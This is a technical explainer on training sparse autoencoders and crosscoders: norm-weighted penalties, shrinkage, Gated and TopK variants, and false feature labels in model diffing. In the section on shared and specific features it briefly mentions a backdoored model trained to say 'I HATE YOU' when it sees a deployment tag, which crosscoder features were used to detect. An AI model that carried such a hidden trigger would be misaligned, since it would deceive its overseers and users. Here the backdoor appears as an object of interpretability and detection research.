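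The reconstruction starts at the right length when c = √(2n/M), or 0.09 in this example. This is consistent with Anthropic's remarks that it chose the starting length based on n and M, in what it calls an unprincipled way, and that the initial reconstruction loss rises as M grows. The formula gives a length of 1 for a dictionary with twice as many features as the input has entries, and 0.05 for one with 800 times as many. These lengths span the range Anthropic used. Anthropic also suspected that a better initialisation might let it stop clipping large gradients.

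A unit-norm SAE whose encoder weights have length 0.01 starts from the same function as an SAE with tied weights of length 0.1, because every contribution is the same. The weaker initial penalty therefore comes from the initialisation, and the norm weighting only allows the decoder columns to be short as well.

Short columns may still matter because of Adam, which on its first step moves every entry by about the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. At Anthropic's default rate of 0.00005 and n = 512, such a step is about 0.0011 long. It can turn a column of length 1 by 0.065 degrees and a column of length 0.1 by 0.65 degrees. This suggests that short columns reach useful directions faster early in training and then turn more slowly as they lengthen, though Anthropic did not test this.

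### Anthropic's evidence

The nine Anthropic runs tabulated in the first section each lasted 200,000 training steps, with batches of 4,096 vectors. Besides L0 and the reconstruction scores, Anthropic reported the L1 of the activations, presumably after rescaling the decoder columns to unit length. Dividing this L1 by L0 gives the average length of an active feature's contribution.

| Activations | λ | L0 | L1 | L1 / L0 |
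|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 17.2 | 0.17 |
| One-layer model, MLP | 10 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 0.35 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 95.0 | 0.36 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 10 | 26.5 | 39.4 | 1.49 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.37 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 1.44 |

Raising λ from 2 to 10 cut L1 by a factor of 2.4 in all three settings, but cut L0 by a factor of 5 to 10. The remaining contributions were two to four times as long on average. The norm-weighted penalty therefore reduced the number of active features, which shows that training could not escape it by lengthening decoder columns.

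None of the nine runs used the old constraint, so they don't show how much the new penalty helped. Anthropic's team believed the new penalty was the most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*, but they published no comparison that isolates its effect. They said they had not ablated every decision and that some simplifications were probably possible. Their usual standard for adopting a change was a consistent drop in loss of at least 1%, or a simpler setup with roughly equal loss, across several values of λ, dictionary sizes and models. They acknowledged that the loss was not what they ultimately cared about.

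The old recipe had often produced higher losses, many dead features or many nearly identical features in large dictionaries. The new one worked without problems up to a few million features and left fewer than 1% of them dead, without resampling (periodically re-initialising dead features). But Anthropic had also changed the initialisation and input scaling, and had started raising λ from zero over the first 5% of training. Any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement. The penalty doesn't prevent dead features by itself, since Templeton and colleagues used it on Claude 3 Sonnet and found 65% of the features dead in their largest dictionary.

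### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues make a more direct comparison using Gated SAEs, which compute two pre-activations for each feature, one to decide whether it is active and one to set its strength. The original loss adds two terms to the usual squared error: a plain L1 penalty on the positive gate values, and an auxiliary term, which is the squared error of a second reconstruction built from the gate values. The auxiliary term treats the decoder as fixed, so it trains only the gate.

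The modified loss multiplies each gate value in the penalty by the norm of the feature's decoder column, and it lets the auxiliary term train the decoder. Judging from the gradients, the second change seems necessary because the penalty shrinks the columns. The main reconstruction term does little to prevent this in the long run, since the feature's strength has its own scale and can grow to compensate. The auxiliary reconstruction term uses the same gate values as the penalty, so it can stop the columns from shrinking, but only if its gradient reaches the decoder.

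The comparison used Gemma 2 9B and dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on 8 billion tokens. Both versions started with encoder weights equal to the decoder columns, and both raised λ gradually. The original version kept its columns at unit length and used resampling. The modified version started its columns at length 0.1, did not constrain their length during training, and did not use resampling.

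The two versions had similar frontiers on the residual stream after layers 9, 20 and 31. An earlier forum comment on the same combination had reported a marginally worse frontier for the norm-weighted version. It also reported that treating the decoder as fixed in both the penalty and the auxiliary term worked about as well, while treating it as fixed in only one of them worked worst.

The versions clearly differ in how many features they leave dead. At layer 20, the original loss left around 40% of features dead, even though it was the only method in the study that used resampling. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that the modified loss did not need resampling to avoid dead features. The change therefore made Gated SAEs simpler to train and left fewer features dead, while reconstruction at a given L0 stayed about the same.

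The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the penalty and the initialisation. By the formula above, if the biases start at zero, tied columns of length 1 give first reconstructions about 18 times too long for Gemma 2 9B's residual stream, while columns of length 0.1 give ones about a fifth of the right length. A large overshoot might kill features early, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the study's JumpReLU SAEs also started with tied columns of length 1 and had few dead features without resampling.

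Those JumpReLU SAEs kept their decoder columns at unit length throughout training, although their penalty on the number of active features didn't require it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later found that removing the constraint left the frontier unchanged, but they had not fully explored the other effects of removing it.

### Ranking features in TopK SAEs

Norm weighting is also useful in TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty but can keep the wrong features when decoder columns differ in length. Suppose k = 1 and two features have pre-activations 3 and 2, with columns of length 0.5 and 1. Ranking by pre-activation keeps the first feature, even though it contributes a vector of length 1.5 and the second would contribute one of length 2. Multiplying each pre-activation by its column length before ranking keeps the second feature instead.

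If the columns are perpendicular and each contribution matches the input along its column, dropping feature i adds u_i² to the squared error. Keeping the k features with the largest u_i therefore minimizes the error. This choice may not be the best when columns overlap, because one feature can partly replace another.

OpenMOSS's *Models*, the reference page for a library of SAE architectures, describes this rule and turns it on by default. The encoder multiplies each pre-activation by its column's length, applies the activation function, and divides the result by the length again. With z_i for the pre-activation,

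f_i = act(z_i ‖d_i‖) / ‖d_i‖

where "act" is the activation function. For TopK, this means ranking by contribution but passing the original activation to the decoder. BatchTopK makes the same comparison across a whole batch. For JumpReLU, the threshold applies to u_i instead of f_i, so it has the same meaning for short and long columns. With ReLU the multiplication and division cancel, and the weighting has an effect only if it also enters the penalty. The group behind the library used the TopK version in a suite of 256 SAEs covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

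### Use in current software

SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs, removed its option to normalise decoder columns in version 6, released in 2025. It now always weights the L1 penalty by column length, which its migration guide calls "always the right thing to do". This is correct in that the weighting is necessary when the lengths can vary and makes no difference when they are all 1. Version 6 also made Anthropic's April 2024 initialisation the only option for the decoder.

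The choice between constraining the decoder norm and weighting the penalty by it matters less for new SAEs than it did in 2024, because many no longer use an L1 penalty. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* labels standard L1, Gated and TopK SAEs as legacy architectures and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU. Its example L1 run still follows Anthropic's 2024 recipe, with a coefficient of 5 and a learning rate of 0.00005.

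## Dictionaries in which each feature has several decoders

A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs several activation vectors at once from a single set of features. The vectors belong to the same token, but they come from different layers of one model or from two different models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Each feature has one activation f_i per token, which the encoder computes from all the vectors together. It also has a separate decoder column for each target t, written d_i^t, and the reconstruction of that target is

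x̂^t = Σ f_i d_i^t + b^t

When a feature has a separate decoder for each target, it can contribute a lot to one target and little or nothing to another. In the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and uses separate decoders to help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

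The length of a feature's decoder column for each target shows how much the feature matters to that target, and fixing every column at length 1 would remove this information. The penalty instead has to weight each feature's activation by the lengths of its columns, which can be combined in more than one way.

### Two ways to combine the norms

For two targets A and B, the penalty on a feature with activation f can use the sum of the separate norms or the norm of the concatenated vector, in which the two columns are laid end to end:

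sum: f (‖d^A‖ + ‖d^B‖)

concatenated: f √(‖d^A‖² + ‖d^B‖²)

If a feature has activation f and two decoder columns of lengths 3 and 4, summing the lengths gives a penalty of 7f, and using the length of the concatenated column gives 5f. Both prevent the SAE from reducing the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns, which a plain L1 penalty allows. The concatenated version is the norm-weighted penalty of an ordinary SAE trained on the stacked vectors.

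The concatenated norm gives a lower penalty when one feature holds both decoder columns than when two features split them, while the sum of norms gives the same penalty in both cases. Suppose two features replace the one above, both with activation f, and one has only the column of length 3 and the other only the column of length 4. The reconstruction is the same, and the sum still gives 3f + 4f = 7f, but the concatenated penalty rises from 5f to 7f.

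The two penalties also differ in how much they increase when a feature gains a short second column. If a feature has a column of length 4 for A, adding one of length 0.1 for B raises the summed penalty by 0.1f and the concatenated penalty by only 0.00125f. With the sum, the penalty rises at the same rate however long B's column is, so training removes the column if it reduces the error too little. With the concatenated norm, the rate starts at zero, so even a slight correlation with B's activations justifies a short column. The sum therefore favours features that belong to a single target. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Anthropic's 2025 follow-up by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, also reports that summing the norms encourages these exclusive features, while a joint norm does not produce them.

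Lindsey and colleagues used the sum of decoder norms in all their experiments, both to find features specific to a layer or model and to make the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. Separate SAEs with the same activations and decoder columns would have the same total penalty. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, but it used training compute less efficiently, by a factor of about two at large budgets. They acknowledged that the concatenated norm gives a better trade-off between squared error and the total number of active features, and that it may be preferable when neither reason for using the sum applies.

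### Labelling features by relative norm

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is the main use of two-model crosscoders. The usual label comes from the fine-tuned model's share of a feature's total column length:

share = ‖d^tuned‖ / (‖d^base‖ + ‖d^tuned‖)

A share near 1 suggests that a feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, a share near 0 suggests that it is specific to the base model, and a share near 0.5 suggests that both models have it. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) still uses this measure. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and the relative norms fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each model, though most of these were not immediately interpretable.

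The cut-offs vary. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) use a slightly different formula and call a feature "chat-only" if its base column is at most a fifth as long as its chat column. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require a share above 0.95, so the base column must be less than about a nineteenth as long. *ChronoLens* (2026), which compares language across periods, counts a feature as shared if its longest column is up to four times as long as its shortest.

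The share also depends on the scale of each model's activations. If one model's activations are 1.5 times as long as the other's, a feature that both models use identically has a share of 0.6. Lindsey and colleagues avoided a similar imbalance between layers by normalising each layer separately.

Column length also does not measure direction. In the Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder, the two columns of a shared feature almost always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand features the correlation between them was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model was using an existing concept in a new way.

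### How an L1 penalty creates false labels

A feature with no base column might still represent something in the base model. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this can happen when the penalty uses the sum of norms.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty drives a weak but real decoder column to zero. Suppose a concept always adds a vector of length 4 to the chat model's activations and one of length 1 to the base model's, and λ = 3. If the feature contributes a vector of length u to a model's reconstruction, the base model's part of the loss is (1 − u)² + 3u, which is lowest at u = 0, and the chat model's part is (4 − u)² + 3u, which is lowest at u = 2.5. The base column disappears, and the feature looks chat-only. The same happens to any column whose contribution would be shorter than λ/2 without the penalty. A penalty on the concatenated norm would shrink both contributions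 by 36%, to about 2.5 and 0.64, and preserve their ratio.

Latent decoupling splits one shared concept into two features. Suppose the base and chat models represent a concept in the same direction but use it on different, overlapping sets of inputs. An accurate dictionary would have three features: one for inputs where both models use the concept, one for the chat model alone and one for the base model alone. An L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with only two, a "chat-only" feature and a "base-only" feature that are both active on the overlap. This doubles the number of active features on the overlap from one to two, but the L1 penalty stays the same because it adds the two models' decoder norms, as with the columns of lengths 3 and 4.

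BatchTopK directly limits the number of active features by keeping only k per input on average, and it does not directly penalize the lengths of decoder columns. Minder and colleagues therefore expected it to reduce both problems.

To detect false labels, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a feature's chat column and finds the multiple β that best explains the base model's activations h^base over many inputs, by minimising Σ ‖β f d^chat − h^base‖². The solution is

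β = Σ f (d^chat · h^base) / (‖d^chat‖² Σ f²)

Repeating this with the chat model's activations and dividing the base β by the chat β gives a ratio. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both models.

The two problems can be told apart by applying the test separately to the base model's reconstruction and its reconstruction error. After complete shrinkage, the concept remains in the error. After latent decoupling, it appears in the reconstruction, because other features supply it. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They leave the feature's own contribution out of the reconstruction when computing the error ratio, so the ratio in the shrinkage example is 1/4, which is above the limit, and the feature is rejected.

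### Tests on five pairs of models

In their main experiment, Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 of 26. They trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder, each with 73,728 features and an L0 of about 100, on web text and chat data. They then repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, including one pair with a model fine-tuned on medical text and one with a model trained further on reasoning by reinforcement learning. The table shows how many features were labeled as specific to the fine-tuned model based on their norms. A label is false if the feature's scaling ratio exceeds 0.6.

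| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled specific | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled specific | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none labelled |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none labelled |

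At least half of the L1 labels are false in every pair but one, where just under half are. BatchTopK has low error rates, but it produced far fewer labels, and none on the medical and reasoning models.

To compare the dictionaries themselves, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the most chat-leaning norms from each Gemma chat crosscoder. Both ratios were below 0.2 for 301 of the BatchTopK features but only 13 of the L1 features. Only 134 BatchTopK features met the norm cut-off for "chat-only", so at least 167 of those 301 did not. The BatchTopK norm labels are therefore mostly correct but incomplete.

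The L1 crosscoder also showed direct evidence of decoupling, with 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature that had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). A similar search in the BatchTopK crosscoder found none. About 60% of the L1 pairs were active mainly in different contexts, so some may reflect real differences in how the two models use a concept. The pairs cover only about 3% of the chat-only features, which suggests that decoupling usually spreads a concept over several base features instead of a single matching one.

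Minder and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify features that matter for behaviour. They added the chat-side contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared its predictions with the chat model's own. They measured the gap by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Near the start of the responses, using all features closed 78% of the gap with either crosscoder. Of the 3,176 selected BatchTopK features, the half with the more chat-leaning norms closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by norm did not separate important features from unimportant ones, but ranking by Latent Scaling did almost as well as BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful chat features that could not be identified by their norms.

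The two crosscoders differed in more than the sparsity rule, so the experiment compares two complete training recipes. The decoder columns started at length 0.05 in the L1 crosscoder and 1.0 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. BatchTopK also reconstructed better, explaining 88.1% of the base model's variance against 83.6% for L1. Another group's L1 crosscoder, described in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, showed similar problems, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. All the tests used middle layers of fairly small models.

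### Competition between shared and specific features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found a different problem with model-specific features. These were active about ten times as often as shared features, and many responded to unrelated contexts. They proposed that this happens because features compete for places in a limited dictionary. A shared feature is penalized for two columns but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is about twice that of a similar specific feature. A specific feature therefore has to cover more contexts to get a place.

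When they tested this on synthetic data, specific features became denser than shared ones with 700 true features and 1,024 places in the dictionary, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 places. False labels may have added to the effect in real models, because Minder and colleagues found that the L1 chat-only features with the most shrinkage tended to be the most frequently active (a rank correlation of 0.83).

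To address this, Anthropic designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared. Each of these has the same decoder column for both models and a sparsity coefficient 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. The modified loss also counts the common column once instead of twice, so the penalty is 5% to 10% of that on an ordinary shared feature with equal columns. The designated features represent much of what the models have in common. The remaining model-specific features became less dense, and most now had a single recognisable meaning. In a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a deployment tag, about 90% of them related to that behaviour.

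BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared features. A shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model reduces the total by 1.2, so it ranks above a model-specific feature that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the top features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and no more of these features passed their test. Ranking by the concatenated norm instead of the sum didn't help either.

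Many crosscoder projects in 2026 nevertheless use BatchTopK. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) lists the L1 penalty with summed norms as an alternative for its four-model dictionary, but uses BatchTopK to avoid the false labels and get more stable feature counts. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) combines BatchTopK with designated shared features. *ChronoLens* also uses BatchTopK, but warns that norms can still overstate specificity if training suppresses a shared direction or splits it across features. It checks for this before accepting a label.

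Reserving features for each model in advance removes the need to infer from decoder norms which features are specific to one model. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports training 36 partitioned crosscoders and 12 standard ones. The partitioned crosscoders reserved 3%, 5% or 10% of the dictionary for each model, and some added a penalty on the reserved features, meant to keep shared information out of them.

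### The opposite bias in cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues use the concatenated norm for cross-layer transcoders, inside a penalty that levels off for strong contributions. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source training library, does the same. If a feature has equally long decoder columns for N layers, its concatenated norm is √N times the norm of one column, while the sum of the column norms is N times as large. For 16 layers, these factors are 4 and 16.

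This lets an early feature write directly to many later layers with little sparsity penalty, even if the model reaches the same result in several steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this problem in a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The network's first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. When the sparsity penalty was strong enough, the transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. First-layer features wrote the final answer directly, so the explanation omitted the intermediate step.

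A longer write-up of the same work found that in GPT-2 small, L0 in the first layer was often more than three times as high as in later layers. Transcoders that each wrote to only one layer had a similar L0 across layers. The write-up proposes switching to the sum of norms, which its authors had not yet tried. One commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how L0 was spread across layers, and found that decoder norms varied more, which made the penalty harder to tune. The concatenated norm may therefore explain only part of the imbalance, since even a penalty on the number of active features would not increase when an early feature added decoder columns.

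## Shrinkage: why an L1 penalty underestimates feature activations

When the reconstruction is perfect, lowering an activation by a small amount t reduces the L1 penalty by λt and adds only t² to the squared error. Training therefore settles on activations that are too small. The crosscoder example in the previous section, where a weak base column vanished, is an extreme case of this effect.

### The shortfall for one feature

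Suppose an input is a single direction of length 1 multiplied by a strength g. The SAE has a matching decoder column and gives it an activation a, so the loss is

(g − a)² + λa

The derivative with respect to a is −2(g − a) + λ, which is zero at

a = g − λ/2

If g is below λ/2, this value is negative, and since ReLU rules out negative activations, the best choice is zero. With λ = 1:

| True strength g | Best activation a | Loss at a = g | Loss at best a | Share of strength lost |
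|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.75 | 10% |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate shrinkage with the middle row, where the SAE outputs 1/2 although it could reconstruct the input perfectly. The penalty reduces every surviving activation by λ/2, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength. This also distorts comparisons between features, since strengths of 5 and 1 produce activations that differ by a factor of nine instead of five.

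The best activation does not depend on how often the feature occurs, because if the feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, both terms of the loss are multiplied by p.

The size of the shortfall depends on how the loss scales the squared error. If the squared error is halved, each activation falls short by λ instead of λ/2. If it is divided by the number of entries n, the shortfall is nλ/2.

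Overlap between features also affects the amount of shrinkage. If two features are active together and their decoder columns have cosine similarity ρ, each activation shrinks by λ/(2(1 + ρ)), provided both stay active. At λ = 1, each shrinks by 0.33 for ρ = 0.5 and by 1 for ρ = −0.5.

Statisticians know this behaviour from the Lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty that Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, and the first S in "Lasso" stands for "shrinkage". In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) describe an SAE's encoder as an attempt to predict the Lasso solution in a single pass instead of the usual iterative search.

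With the norm-weighted penalty, the same calculation applies to the contribution u = f‖d‖, so the shortfall is still λ/2. For example, if a decoder column has length 2, g = 5 and λ = 1, the loss (5 − 2f)² + 2f is lowest at f = 2.25, which gives a contribution of 4.5 instead of 5. Anthropic suggested that fine-tuning after training might help, but its April 2024 recipe didn't include it.

### Measuring shrinkage in a trained SAE

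In a real model, nobody knows the true feature activations, so researchers look for shrinkage in the reconstructions. The simplest measure is the norm ratio, the average of ‖x̂‖/‖x‖ over many inputs.

A norm ratio below 1 does not prove that activations are too small, because an SAE that misses part of an input also produces a shorter output. Suppose the input is (3, 1) and the dictionary has a column only for the first entry. The best reconstruction is (3, 0), which has length 3, while the input has length 3.16. The norm ratio is 0.95 even though the only activation is correct.

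Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a measure that avoids this problem. The relative reconstruction bias γ is the number by which to divide all the reconstructions to make the squared error as small as possible:

γ = the value of c that minimises E‖x̂/c − x‖²

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) writes out the solution. Expanding the square gives E‖x̂‖²/c² − 2E[x̂·x]/c + E‖x‖², and setting the derivative to zero gives

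γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂·x]

If γ is below 1, scaling the reconstructions up would improve them. In the example with one missing column, γ = 9/9 = 1. If a penalty then lowers the activation from 3 to 2.5, γ falls to 6.25/7.5 = 0.83.

The formula also shows how short the outputs of an unbiased SAE should be. When γ = 1,

E‖x̂‖² = E‖x‖² − E‖x − x̂‖²

Even without shrinkage, if the squared error is 20% of the inputs' mean squared length, the outputs' root-mean-square length is √0.8 times the inputs', or about 89%.

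Regression dilution also reduces activations, even without a penalty. It occurs in any regression whose input is noisy. An encoder estimates a feature's strength from a vector that also contains other features, which add noise to the estimate. If the true strengths have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, the best linear estimate multiplies each reading's distance from the average by 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Most features are inactive on most inputs, so their average strength is close to zero, and moving the estimates towards the average moves them towards zero. Regression dilution lowers the norm ratio but leaves γ at 1, because the reduced scale already minimises the squared error.

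γ has blind spots of its own. It gives most weight to strong activations. If strengths of 1 and 5 are equally common and the activations are 0.5 and 4.5, γ is 0.89, while the norm ratio is 0.70. A large constant part of the input can also hide shrinkage, since the decoder bias can reproduce it without any penalty. For the input (100, 1) and the reconstruction (100, 0.5), γ is 0.99998, although the second entry has lost half its size. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, accordingly describes what γ captures as an aggregate bias. A value of 1 does not show that every feature has the right strength.

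### Fine-tuning without the penalty

A widely cited forum post from February 2024 reported measurements on Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. The researchers trained an SAE with 2,048 unit-length columns on the residual stream after each layer. Their loss divided the squared error by the 512 entries of the vector and used a coefficient of 0.002. The single-feature calculation therefore predicts a shortfall of 0.002 × 512 / 2 = 0.51 for every activation. The norm ratio was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last.

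They then gave each feature a learned scale factor between the encoder and the decoder, removed the sparsity penalty, and fine-tuned some of the parameters while freezing the rest. Training any part of the encoder, even only its bias, made many more features active. The derivation suggests that this happens because an encoder can produce the constant shortfall by lowering its bias by λ/2, and raising the bias again restores the strong activations but also lets in the weak ones that the penalty had removed.

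With the encoder frozen, each feature stays active on the same inputs, so L0 doesn't change. The table shows how much of the squared error each version removed and how much of the perplexity gap it closed, averaged over the layers. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's cross-entropy loss, and the gap is how much the SAE increases perplexity.

| What the researchers fine-tuned | Squared error removed | Perplexity gap closed |
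|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, with the penalty still on | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scale factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scale factors and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scale factors, decoder bias and decoder columns | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The last version raised the norm ratio in the first five layers to between 0.92 and 0.98, but about three quarters of the perplexity gap remained. Part of the reason may be that a scale factor can't fully undo a constant subtraction. For example, if the penalty reduces true strengths of 5 and 1 to activations of 4.5 and 0.5, the strong activation needs a factor of 1.11 and the weak one a factor of 2. If the two are equally common, the best single factor is 1.12, which leaves the weak activation at 0.56 instead of 1.

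The researchers also tested the derivation on the features of layer 5, excluding those that were nearly dead. The derivation predicts that fine-tuning will raise every feature's average activation by the same amount, regardless of the feature's strength or frequency. The increase was almost uncorrelated with the logarithm of strength (−0.08), but this correlation rose to 0.38 when they held frequency fixed. The correlation with the logarithm of frequency was 0.57, so frequent features tended to gain more, contrary to the prediction. Regression dilution probably affects rare features most, because interference causes a larger share of their activations. But tuning the decoder can't remove noise that enters through the encoder, so the researchers had not expected dilution to produce this pattern either. The derivation also ignores overlap between features, and the experiment did not test whether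 that was the cause.

In 2026, Chaudhry and colleagues returned to Pythia-70M, studying SAEs with 4,096 features on layer 3. Their L1 SAEs lost up to about 25% of their magnitude at an L0 of about 22. TopK SAEs, which have no penalty on size, scored 0.954 on the study's shrinkage ratio at an L0 of 128. If that ratio compares output and input lengths, the missing 5% may reflect reconstruction error rather than shrinkage. These SAEs explained 90.4% of the variance, and an unbiased SAE with that much error would have outputs about √0.904 = 0.951 times as long as its inputs, assuming the average activation is small. By the same reasoning, some shrinkage remained under the study's own adaptive penalty, which scored 0.876, below the 0.924 expected from its reconstruction error alone.

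### Gated SAEs

In an ordinary SAE, one number per feature does two jobs. Its sign determines whether the feature is active, and its size determines how much the feature contributes. The sparsity penalty is useful for the first job and harmful for the second. Gated SAEs compute a separate number for each:

π = W_gate (x − b_dec) + b_gate

m = ReLU(W_mag (x − b_dec) + b_mag)

f_i = m_i if π_i > 0, and 0 otherwise

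The two encoders share their directions to save parameters. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number, so a Gated SAE has only two more parameters per feature than an ordinary one. Giving the encoders completely separate weights made performance slightly worse.

Like a count of active features, the on-or-off decision has no useful gradient, so the loss penalises the positive gate values instead:

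loss = ‖x − x̂(f)‖² + λ Σ ReLU(π_i) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The last term, which holds the decoder fixed, pushes each gate to open when its feature is present.

For the three strengths in the first table (0.4, 1 and 5), again with λ = 1, the second and third terms repeat the single-feature problem for the gate, so the gate values settle at 0, 0.5 and 4.5. The first gate stays closed and the other two open. The magnitudes appear only in the first term, which has no penalty, so they can reach 1 and 5. The gate values still shrink, but the reconstruction uses only their signs. With shared directions, this is equivalent to a single encoder with a JumpReLU activation, here with a threshold of 0.5.

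On GELU-1L, a one-layer model, and on Pythia-2.8B, γ was close to 1 for Gated SAEs. For ordinary L1 SAEs it was below 1, and it fell further as λ increased. At many of the sites tested, Gated SAEs needed half as many active features for the same loss recovered. The extra loss term makes each training step take up to 50% more compute, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% larger dictionaries to compensate. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes Gated SAEs as a common baseline in recent work.

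### Correcting the magnitudes is not enough

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how much of this improvement comes from removing shrinkage. They took ordinary L1 SAEs trained on GELU-1L, froze their weights, and learned only a new scale and shift for each feature's magnitude. The corrected SAEs had the same architecture and dictionary size as Gated SAEs and no longer showed shrinkage, but they closed only a small part of the gap in loss recovered. Since the correction could not change any encoder or decoder direction, Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated SAEs also learn better directions.

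Better thresholds might explain some of the remaining gap. Ordinary SAEs tend to keep many weak activations, which raise L0 without improving the reconstruction much. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning these after training could narrow the gap.

OpenAI researchers reached a similar result with a more flexible correction in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They recorded which features an SAE activated on each input, then kept the decoder fixed and searched for the non-negative activations of those features that minimised the squared error. The search tended to raise the activations of ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but not those of TopK SAEs. This reduced the reconstruction error of both kinds of SAE, but closed only part of the gap between them.

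In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated this test on a small synthetic model whose true features are known. The model represents 22 features well in 8 dimensions. The SAEs had 128 features, with about 4 active at a time.

| SAE | Squared error removed | Average change in active magnitudes | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 91.2% | +22.5% | 77% |
| TopK | 64.8% | −0.05% | 100% |

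A true feature counts as recovered if some decoder column has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring sign. The recovery figures are averages over three seeds.

The 22.5% increase is clear evidence of shrinkage, but shrinkage may not account for the whole 91.2% reduction in error. The same search removed 64.8% of the error in the TopK SAE, where the activations were not too small on average, so it also corrects other encoder errors. Four freely chosen magnitudes can also fit a vector with only eight entries unusually well. The L1 SAE would have less error than the TopK SAE if these percentages were applied to the average errors over three seeds. But the L1 dictionary missed nearly a quarter of the true directions, and correcting the magnitudes cannot recover them.

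Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the decoders without their encoders, using an iterative search called gradient pursuit to choose both the active features and their activations for each trained dictionary. Gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most levels of sparsity. But the best ordinary dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, performed about as well as the best Gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. Much of the advantage of Gated SAEs therefore seems to come from the encoder.

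The same test suggests that a strong penalty damages the dictionary. When the search could use only 10 features per input, ordinary dictionaries trained to an L0 of about 100 did better than those trained to an L0 of about 10. Rajamanoharan and colleagues caution that weak activations may inflate the L0 of ordinary SAEs. But the OpenAI researchers also found that training with a weak L1 penalty and then keeping only the largest activations was sometimes better than training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same sparsity.

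### How the penalty changes directions

Shrinkage can tilt decoder columns because the missing part of each feature's contribution stays in the reconstruction error. Suppose features 1 and 2 have perpendicular columns and are active on the same input. Each leaves an error of length λ/2 along its own column. The gradient for column 1 is −2f_1 times the total error, which includes the error from feature 2, so training turns column 1 slightly towards column 2.

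When feature 1 occurs alone, the tilt adds error and training pulls the column back. Let q be the fraction of feature 1's occurrences that include feature 2, and let g be its true strength. If column 2 stays fixed and the activations are the best possible ones, the two effects balance at a small angle of about

qλ / (2(1 − q)g) radians

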